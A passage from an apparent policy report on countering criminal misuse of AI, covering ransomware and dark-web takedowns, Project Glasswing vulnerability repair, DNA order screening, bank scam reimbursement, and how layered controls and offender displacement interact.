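Drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, recover in a similar way. In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (2020), Abeer ElBahrawy and colleagues used Bitcoin payment records to study 24 unexpected closures, whose causes included police raids and thefts by the operators. Customers moved quickly to other markets, usually the largest one still open. The most active customers were the most likely to move.

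In 2017, Dutch police secretly took over a dark-web market called Hansa and ran it for 27 days. Meanwhile, the FBI closed the larger AlphaBay, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police were collecting their messages and addresses. In *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh found signs that the operation hurt sellers more than an ordinary closure. Some who moved to another market took new names and so lost the reputations that had attracted buyers.

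The Hansa operation removed a website and left sellers unsure which markets were safe. Police could use the same approach against a forum that sells altered AI models, but running an illegal service raises ethical problems. Letting customers make sexual images of children or classmates would be much harder to justify than letting drug sales continue for a few weeks, as Dutch officers did while running Hansa.

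### LockBit, Endgame and ransomware payments

LockBit was the most active ransomware group when police from ten countries acted against it in February 2024. Its core team supplied the software to criminals called affiliates, who broke into companies and kept most of the ransom. In Operation Cronos, the police seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people. Britain's National Crime Agency also took over the site where LockBit published stolen data and used it to publish information about the group.

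LockBit had a new site within a week, but it had lost the trust of many affiliates. In May the NCA named the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him. The NCA reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%, and that 69 of the 194 affiliates it had identified remained active. The NCA was assessing its own operation, but Chainalysis, an independent company that traces cryptocurrency, found that LockBit's income also fell, by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

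Some LockBit affiliates moved to a newer group, RansomHub. LockBit itself released a new version of its software in September 2025. The damage to LockBit was therefore much larger and longer-lasting than the damage to ransomware as a whole.

An earlier seizure may have made things worse. After the FBI disrupted a rival group, ALPHV, in December 2023, ALPHV's administrator told affiliates they could attack hospitals. In February 2024, affiliates crippled Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States. The company paid $22 million, and ALPHV's leaders then disappeared with the money.

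Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, targets loaders, the programs that criminals use to install ransomware on a hacked computer. Many groups can use the same loader, so loaders look like a good chokepoint. Police took down more than 100 servers in May 2024, about 300 a year later and 1,025 in November 2025. They also questioned customers of the loader SmokeLoader after identifying them from a seized database. But server counts measure police effort and don't show whether crime fell. DanaBot, a program the operation targeted in May 2025, was back about six months later.

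Chainalysis estimates that victims paid ransomware groups about $1.25 billion in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Groups claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, so payments per claimed victim fell by roughly 39%. These figures are uncertain because groups invent some victims and Chainalysis keeps finding payments it had missed. Its first estimate for 2024 was $814 million.

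The police deserve only part of the credit for the fall in ransom payments. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware groups, found that 85% of its clients' cases ended in payment in early 2019, but only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups and less trust in criminals' promises probably explain much of that change. LockBit contributed to the loss of trust by keeping data that victims had paid to have deleted, which police found on its servers.

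### Safe havens

A country becomes a safe haven for cybercriminals when it refuses both to extradite suspects and to try them at home. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Germany doesn't extradite its citizens outside the EU either, except to international courts, but German prosecutors will usually try the suspects themselves.

A government may tolerate hackers because they bring in money and attack only foreigners. Many ransomware programs shut down if they detect a Russian keyboard setting. Hackers can also be useful to the state. The US Treasury accused the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian crime group, of working for Russian intelligence.

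Police cooperation also depends on political relations. In January 2022, Russia arrested 14 people linked to the ransomware group REvil at the request of the United States. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Four of the defendants received five-year sentences in June 2025 but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody.

Indictments and sanctions can still make a criminal's life harder. After the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in 2019, American victims risked penalties for paying it. The group renamed its ransomware several times and later used LockBit's, which suggests the sanctions were costing it money. Khoroshev can't safely travel to most of Europe. Publishing a name also shows other criminals that the police have infiltrated the group.

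Police can arrest suspects who travel to or live in a country that cooperates. Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, a Russian-Israeli accused of writing software for LockBit, in August 2024 and extradited him to the United States in March 2025. Even those convicted may not serve their full sentences. American agents detained Roman Seleznev, a Russian, in the Maldives in 2014, and he was serving 27 years for stealing card details when the United States returned him to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

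Countries that shelter cybercriminals can also stop doing so. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running fraud compounds that used forced labour, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in Bitcoin. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, so the United States did not get custody of him, though it had already secured the Bitcoin.

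### Criminal cases involving AI

Prosecutors have already brought cases over crimes committed with AI. In February 2025, Japanese police arrested three teenagers accused of using ChatGPT to improve a program that broke into mobile-phone accounts. That April, Spanish police arrested six people over an investment fraud advertised with deepfakes of celebrities. Investigators put the losses at €19 million and the number of victims at 208.

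In other cases the AI output was itself illegal. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who had allegedly sold access to AI-made images of child abuse. His customers paid a small sum online for a password. By the end of February 2025, police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. In 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

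Police can solve large numbers of cases when they can get the platform's data and the suspects live nearby. South Korean police recorded 4,413 online sexual offences in the year to October 2025 and solved 3,411 of them, or 77%. Deepfakes accounted for 1,553 of the recorded offences, and most of the deepfake suspects were teenagers. Telegram, where many of the images circulated, began answering Korean police requests in late 2024.

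British police have had more trouble with sexual images made by Grok, which is built into X. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several investigations stalled because officers couldn't identify the suspects, obtain information from X or pursue people abroad. The conduct was already a crime in Britain, so a new offence would not have helped.

Detectives can use Britain's CLOUD Act agreement to get the missing data only if the offence has a maximum sentence of at least three years. When Parliament created the offence of sharing intimate images of adults in 2023, it set the maximum at two. Unless a case also involves a child, blackmail or another more serious crime, detectives probably have to rely on X's voluntary help or a formal request that could take a year.

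Police could ask X on the day a victim complains to preserve the account's records, which would at least stop the company from deleting them during the wait. The Second Additional Protocol would help more, because it allows direct requests for subscriber details however short the sentence for the offence. Britain and the United States have signed it but not ratified it. Even then, the details might lead only to a disposable email address and a VPN.

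## Protecting the targets when the offender cannot be stopped

Defences such as repairing security flaws and delaying bank transfers work even if nobody knows who the offender is. An offender can hide from investigators with a disposable email address and a VPN, but hiding doesn't help a hacker exploit a flaw that has already been repaired, or a fraudster collect a transfer that the bank has delayed. However, someone has to pay for these defences and put them in place before the attack.

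### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing who can get it. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use succeeds, and further damage follows. Controls on chips and model access target the first two stages, and adaptation targets the other three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

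In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff to steal secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can also train staff to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence). As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what they have stolen.

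The table applies the three categories to the threats in this section.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | Threat of prosecution | Repairing flaws before attackers use them | Backups and spare equipment |
| A dangerous virus made with AI's help | Refusing to sell the DNA | Vaccines and protective equipment | Treatment for people who fall ill |
| A scam using a cloned voice | Closing accounts that receive stolen money | Delaying suspicious transfers | Reimbursing the victim |

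Some adaptation happens without a plan, as when people grow suspicious of unexpected phone calls. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, which people had to organise. Societies also took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they are unlikely to have that long to adapt to AI.

### The time before a capability spreads

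Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that governments should concentrate on using the time they have before dangerous AI models spread. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

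Toner objects because the cost of matching any given level of ability is falling rapidly, a trend Ball also describes. A rule against a fixed ability therefore has to cover more developers, including smaller ones, every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

Toner doesn't conclude that governments should do nothing. The period between a leading developer's first demonstration of an ability and its general availability is an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming. Preparation works if

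time to deploy the defence < time until offenders obtain the capability

with both times starting on the day defenders learn of the capability. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying an open release, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a dangerous ability before anyone has built it. Defenders can also work faster. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

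### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to use such a buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar model. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more partners.

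Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs there have been much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures for reports and repairs, and *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the November figures.

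| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Recorded as fixed | 97 | 217 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 4% |

People have to check most of the model's findings before reporting them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October but had been able to review only about 6,000. Maintainers then have to write the fixes, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

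VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the 217 recorded fixes a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, a security company, compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is too harsh because maintainers had not heard about most of those findings. But recorded fixes rose by only 15 between early September and early November, while Anthropic made thousands more findings public. Poor reports also use up time that maintainers need for real flaws. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and accepted only six, all as low severity.

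The number of fixes is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed fixes at the end of November, about 12% of the flaws reported. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic's public ledger may have missed many fixes. The ledger also leaves out most of the partners' own fixes. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total for November.

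The difference between Mozilla and the volunteers is probably due more to staffing than to AI. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. For open-source software, paying maintainers to write and test patches would probably do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

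VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and it doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. The low count is weak evidence either way, because attackers may have had little use for the flaws, or the flaws may have been fixed before attackers could use them.

### From a repair to a safe computer

A software patch protects only the computers that have installed it. According to Eclypsium, a security company, the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach report found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine notes that the data end in October 2025, so the slowdown began before Mythos Preview.

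Meanwhile, the buffer was running out. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could also build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other tests partly support their finding. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model it had tested, though the model completed only 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and trailed the leading models.

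The defenders' head start was therefore about five months, or 150 days. The table compares this with the time it takes to protect four kinds of software. The 14 days for writing a library's patch is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and the 43 days for installing it is Verizon's median. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Software | Find the flaw | Check and report it | Write the repair | Install it | Total | Result |
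|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 30 days | 7 | 14 | 7 | 58 | 92 days early |
| Open-source library, prompt report | 30 days | 30 | 14 | 43 | 117 | 33 days early |
| Open-source library, report delayed by a backlog | 30 days | 90 | 14 | 43 | 177 | 27 days late |
| Hospital equipment that needs a technician's visit | 30 days | 30 | 90 | 180 | 330 | 180 days late |

Adding enough reviewers to cut the delayed library's checking time from 90 days to 60 would bring the total down to 147 days, just inside the limit. Delaying the open model's release by another month would have had the same effect, but defenders could not make Zhipu wait.

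These totals are optimistic. Anthropic's 14-day average can include only repaired flaws, and most reported flaws were still open. A median of 43 days also means that half the organisations that finish patching take longer. Thousands of users can remain exposed even when a defence reaches most users in time.

Users need to install a repair quickly once it is published, because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), developers will normally have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before the company makes it public, starting in January 2027. The company will also publish full technical details 30 days after a repair is available, instead of 45. Anthropic says different models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret for three months no longer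 protects users.

Faster disclosure puts pressure on slow developers but will harm some users. If organisations install these fixes at the pace Verizon measured, more than half will still be vulnerable when the details are published. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

It is too early to say how much damage the open model will do. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. But victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

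### Who decides which defenders go first

Anthropic chose on its own to withhold Mythos Preview from general release and to decide who could use it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls the decision reasonable but objects that no government could have required it. Another company might have released the same model to everyone. The article also says that unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks. It proposes that regulators test the most capable models before release and have the power to pause those that exceed a defined threshold.

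Lawfare warns that if the standards for approval are obscure, a company's relations with the government may matter as much as the safety of its model. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. They could also settle who gets early access, which matters because a water company has as good a claim to protection as a bank but less influence with AI developers.

Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened access in October by combining Glasswing with its scheme for vetted security professionals and creating three levels of access. But neither another company's restraint nor an American power to pause releases could have stopped Zhipu from publishing its model.

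### Checking orders for DNA

Someone trying to make a dangerous virus or toxin can get advice from an AI model, but they also need physical materials, often including made-to-order DNA. Customers order this DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, which gives the company a chance to refuse before it makes and ships the DNA.

The company screens both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and an expert examines any close match. The company also asks customers who they are, where they work and why they need the material. A match alone is not enough reason to refuse an order, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. If the customer's explanation is unconvincing, the company can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

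Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to do both checks. The consortium has said that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Their screening could catch a smaller share of attackers, because an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen. Companies that do screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have raised concern.

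AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins, without making any of them. Some screening programs missed many of these versions, particularly because they looked for resemblance to known sequences. The researchers warned governments and software developers before publishing, and the developers updated their programs, which then caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work as the originals do.

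The defenders used the buffer successfully, finding the weakness and sending out a repair before any known attack. This was much easier than repairing the world's software, because a few developers could update the programs that many DNA companies use, whereas a flaw in an open-source library may require action from thousands of organisations. The remaining 3% still matters because a single successful attack could start an epidemic.

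A screening update doesn't help if a supplier never screens, which is the main argument for requiring screening by law. At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor the EU legally required every supplier to screen. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were supposed to buy from suppliers that screened, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary.

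Two proposals would go further. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would put duties on companies that sell sensitive biological products, including synthetic DNA. In early 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for American suppliers. Honest companies might welcome such laws, because screening costs money and a competitor that skips it can charge less. But companies elsewhere could still sell by post, so the laws would only partly close the gap.

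### Making banks pay for scams

In a common type of British fraud, a caller pretends to be a bank employee or a relative in trouble and persuades the victim to send money to the fraudster's account. AI can clone the relative's voice. Because the customer approved the payment, banks could often refuse to refund it. Under a voluntary code from 2019, refund rates varied widely between banks. In 2022, TSB reimbursed 91% of the money its customers lost this way, while Allied Irish Bank reimbursed 10%.

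Since 7 October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks can deduct up to £100, and can refuse claims from customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent, but they can't refuse vulnerable customers for negligence.

The duty to reimburse customers gives banks a reason to prevent scams that previously cost them little. Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year, and better checks costing £2 million would halve the losses. Without the duty, the bank would spend £2 million to save its customers £5 million and gain nothing directly. If it has to cover half the losses, the same checks save it £2.5 million. Making the receiving bank share the cost also gives it a reason to check new accounts more carefully, since fraudsters need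 accounts to collect the money.

Banks can also use AI for these checks. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

The duty has helped victims get their money back. The regulator found that in the first three months, banks returned 86% of the money covered by the rules. In 2023, before the rules took effect, victims recovered about 62% of all losses of this kind, a figure that includes some payments the rules don't cover.

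It is less clear whether the duty has prevented fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded losses of £459.7 million in 2023 and £450.7 million in 2024, while the number of cases fell by about a fifth. The duty applied for only the last three months of 2024, so it can explain little of that change, although banks may have prepared early. In the first half of 2025, losses were £257.5 million, 12% higher than a year before, but the number of cases fell by 8%, so the average loss per case rose by about 22%.

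One explanation is that the new checks stop many small scams but not the large investment frauds, where victims may send money repeatedly over months. The £85,000 limit also weakens a bank's incentive to prevent the largest frauds. The rules cover only payments between British accounts, so a fraudster can avoid them by asking for a transfer abroad.

Other companies besides banks could also prevent these scams. UK Finance says about 70% of cases begin online, often on social media, but the platforms pay none of the reimbursement. Australia passed a law in 2025 that can place duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. This follows the logic of the British rule more fully, because a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it.

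### Harms without a patch and targets without money

No software update can protect someone from a nudify service. People could stop posting pictures of themselves, but that would be a heavy burden on millions of potential victims, and a classmate could still photograph them without permission. The right to have an image removed helps only after someone has made it. Compensation and counselling can further reduce the harm, but prevention depends on action against the offender or the offender's suppliers.

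Other targets could defend themselves if they had the money, staff or time. A small hospital may know its equipment is out of date but have no money to replace it and no technician to repair it. Anthropic offers maintainers of important open-source projects free scans and, for some, six months of free access to Claude, but a volunteer with a day job still has to decide whether each reported flaw is real and make sure the repair doesn't break anything.

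Toner suggests a large programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure. Governments could also pay to fix widely used software, since a repaired library protects every user who installs the update, rich or poor. For equipment that nobody can update in time, the practical choices are to disconnect it from the internet or keep a substitute ready, such as a hospital's backup generator. Both cost money, and hospitals in a poor country may have to wait for foreign aid when attackers already have the model.

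## Combining controls against three kinds of offender

Every control misses some offenders. Banks can't stop a sale in cryptocurrency, closing an account doesn't affect a model on someone's own computer, and a poor hospital may not be able to replace unsafe equipment. A regulator can cover some of these gaps by using several controls together. Each control adds more when it stops people the others miss.

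### What an extra control adds

Suppose three controls each stop half of all attempts. If they fail independently, so that getting past one doesn't make an offender any likelier to get past another, the share of attempts that succeed is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of defence but nobody says what a layer is worth. This calculation gives an answer, but only if the controls really are independent. Suppose 20% of offenders use one workaround that defeats all three. They all get through, along with 12.5% of everyone else:

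20% + (80% × 12.5%) = 30%

A fourth control with the same weakness would lower the total only to 25%, and no number of them could bring it below 20%. A fourth control that also stopped half of the people with the workaround would lower the total to 15%. Controls should therefore fail for different reasons. A VPN can defeat an internet provider's block, a website's refusal to serve a country and an age check that applies only in that country. A refusal to process card payments has a different weakness, so it adds more to any one of those controls than the other two would.

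Accidents have taught engineers that a single event can disable several safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a test of code from 12 AI models, in which a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as independent failures would have allowed. A developer that screens customers with several similar AI classifiers may therefore get less protection than it expects.

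Controls can stop many of the same offenders even when no single workaround defeats them all, because some offenders try harder than others. Suppose half of offenders are casual and half are determined, and each control stops 90% of the casual ones but only 10% of the determined ones. Each control then stops half of all offenders, but 36.5% get past all three, and nearly all of those are determined. Adding more controls that deter casual offenders does little to stop the determined ones.

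### Subtracting the people who move

A control that shuts down one supplier may send its customers to another. The net effect is

net effect = gross reduction × (1 − share displaced)

The best measurements come from laws in 25 US states that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from most of these states, while its rivals XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) followed the browsing of about 550,000 people. They compared states before and after Pornhub withdrew with states where it was still available. They could see visits made through a VPN, which most traffic data assign to the wrong place.

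| What happened to time on the 25 most popular sites | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the law | 2.29 | 49% |
| It stayed on complying sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% |
| It moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | 10% |
| It ended | 0.49 | 10% |

Time on complying sites fell by 0.98 minutes, a gross reduction of 21% of all time on the 25 sites. Half of that time moved elsewhere, so the net reduction was 21% × (1 − 0.5), or about 10%. Measuring only Pornhub would have shown a fall of 54%.

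The effect was small mainly because the laws failed to change nearly half of the trade, not because of displacement. If every site had complied and the same share of users had turned to VPNs, total time would have fallen by about 41%, though more people might have used a VPN if they had nowhere else to go. The panel covered adults, mostly on desktop computers, and did not record private browsing, so the exact percentages may not apply to teenagers or phones.

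Displacement is usually smaller offline, where a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood, than online, where a website's customer can find another site in seconds. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting. Displacement was uncommon and, when it occurred, smaller on average than the gain. Offenders can also switch to a different crime, or new people can take up the original one. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes how port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after Rotterdam tightened security. The formula counts such changes only if somebody measures them.

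The evidence on deepfakes is less encouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three sites after MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, a week after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House of Representatives. They used activity in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate the deepfake activity expected without the two events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites. On one, the increase began before either event, so displacement cannot explain all of it. The comparison doesn't show whether these sites gained more activity than MrDeepFakes lost.

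### Matching controls to offenders

A regulator should start from what the offender cannot do without, then add controls with different weaknesses. The table compares the main options for three cases. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence about each control.

| Control | Commercial nudify service abroad | Fraud or ransomware group | Person giving away a hazardous model |
|---|---|---|---|
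| Payment pressure | Strong if someone keeps it up | Moderate, where the group collects or exchanges money | None |
| Hosting, search and app stores | Moderate | Weak, because servers are disposable | Slight, and only in the first hours |
| Bans from hosted AI models | Weak, because open image models are good enough | Moderate while open models are less capable | Weak |
| Limits on computing power | None | Almost none | None for altering a model |
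| Arrest or court order | Strong, but only if police can find the owner | Moderate, for members in cooperative countries | Strong before release, weak afterwards |
| Protecting targets | Hardly any | Strong where it is in place | The main protection after release |

The order of controls matters because some of them warn the offender. Investigators should make test purchases and ask companies to preserve records before anyone seizes a domain name. They should act on several suppliers on the same day, so that the offender can't replace them one at a time. If a victim is in immediate danger, stopping the harm comes first, even if some evidence is lost.

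### A commercial nudify service abroad

This service needs paying customers, a way to collect their money and a site that stays online. It does not need an AI company's permission because it can use an open-weight model. Mantzarlis found that at least two leading sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, which Alibaba released with open weights. Patane (2026), in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, identifies profit as the industry's central motive, so the service is vulnerable to anything that cuts its income.

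The regulator would begin by making test purchases on all the operator's known sites. On a single day, it would give the card networks the evidence from those purchases, ask a court to freeze any revenue the payment companies were holding, and ask the content-delivery network and registrars to drop the sites. Search engines, social networks and app stores would then remove links to the old addresses and to each new one. ISD traced more than 5.7 million visits to nudify tools back to mainstream social media, with YouTube the largest source. A blocking order would then cover any sites that remained. If the investigation identified an owner within reach, that owner would face arrest or a fine.

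Each of these measures can be imperfect and still work, because the service closes once its income falls below its costs. Suppose it earns $10,000 a day and costs $4,000 a day to run. A drop like Civitai's after it lost card payments would cut the service's daily income to $4,700, and losing the quarter that comes through search would cut it to $7,500. The service would survive either loss alone, but both together would cut its income to about $3,525, below its costs.

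The operator will probably open mirror sites, push customers towards cryptocurrency and disguise its card payments. CBS News reported that Clothoff and other services sent payments through phony websites that claimed to sell products such as flowers and photography lessons. A bank that checks only the fake flower shop will see nothing wrong, so investigators have to start each test purchase on the nudify site and repeat it every few weeks.

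Success would mean fewer total visits to the operator's sites and their rivals, longer periods when card payments don't work, and higher prices. A fall in visits to one famous site would prove little, because users may have moved to a rival. ISD found images for as little as $1 each, which gives a baseline for prices.

### A fraud or ransomware group

A group that clones voices or breaks into companies needs victims it can reach, a capable enough model, and a way to receive and spend the money. It can use a hosted model through stolen access keys and keep an open model in reserve. The regulator should therefore begin with protections that work whichever model the group uses. Banks can delay suspicious transfers, and companies can fix security flaws and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. The regulator should then turn to banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, because they can freeze the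 proceeds.

Model developers should then ban the group's accounts and share its technical details with one another. If police are close to identifying a member, developers may do better to preserve the records and briefly delay the ban, unless the group is about to attack someone. Server seizures, arrests, and warnings to the group's customers and affiliates should happen at the same time.

The ban should not come first, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose bans stop 20% of attempted crimes, protection of targets stops 50%, and payment controls stop 40%. If these controls fail independently, 24% of attempts succeed (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the group switches to an open model that is just as good, the bans stop working and the success rate rises to 30%. If the targets lose their protection instead, it rises to 48%.

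The group is likely to buy new keys, switch to an open model, and choose victims in countries with weaker banks. It may also attempt fewer but larger thefts, so the regulator should track total losses as well as the number of victims, the share who pay a ransom, and how long victims take to recover. It should compare these figures across countries, because a fall in Britain is a smaller success if the same group has moved to Ireland.

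### A skilled person giving away a hazardous model

Suppose a programmer has altered an open-weight model so that it gives much better help with making biological weapons, and plans to publish it because they oppose all limits on access to AI. They need little more than a few hours of computing and one successful upload, so banks have no payments to block.

The best time to intervene is before the programmer starts. If the original developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data and tests how easily others could restore it, an altered copy will be less useful. If somebody learns of the plan in time, a trusted colleague or a model-sharing site could contact the programmer, explain the danger and offer a way to share the research with vetted scientists. A principled objector may accept this. Otherwise the authorities would need an urgent court order, which requires the programmer's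 name, a court with jurisdiction and a law that covers the release.

If the model is already public, removing it quickly makes further copies less likely. Suppose each person who downloads it has a 1% chance of posting another copy. If the site removes the file after 50 downloads, there is about a 61% chance that nobody reposts it. After 500 downloads, the chance is below 1%. Model-sharing sites could hold suspicious uploads for review and share digital fingerprints of banned files. But a fingerprint won't match a file that someone has changed slightly, and a public removal may encourage protesters to spread copies.

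The remaining protection has to work without control of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that layers of defence include controls beyond the model, such as those on equipment and reagents. Screening DNA orders and preparing vaccines are also defences of this kind, and both should begin long before anyone announces a release.

Such releases should be rare, so a year without a disaster would not show that the controls worked. The regulator could upload a harmless file with the warning signs of a dangerous one and measure how quickly sites respond. After a real release, it should record how many people downloaded the model before it was removed, and test how much more the model helps a novice than models that were already available do.

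### The burden on people who comply

Identity checks are a common proposal for AI services, and Britain's age checks for pornography show some of their costs. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. The median cost was about £0.06 per check, but losing visitors was more expensive, particularly for free sites that rely on advertising.

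Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after age checks began, though undetected VPN use may explain part of this. Visitor numbers fell sharply at sites that introduced checks. Of 17 sites without checks that Ofcom examined, ten gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), 45% of the British pornography users it surveyed had visited sites that did not comply.

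Pornhub said it had lost 77% of its British visitors, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. It had an interest in making the law look harmful, but it also acted on its complaint. A rule meant to make large sites safer led the largest one to turn new customers away. 404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub* describes the owner's decision to restrict British access from February 2026, after six months of compliance.

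The checks still had some benefit. In an Ofcom study of children aged 8 to 14, 8% visited a pornography site in a month, and half of those visited only sites with checks. But one 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub went on to visit 25 different sites. The same difference between casual and determined users explains how the checks could work on individual sites but, as Ofcom concluded, not yet across the whole sector.

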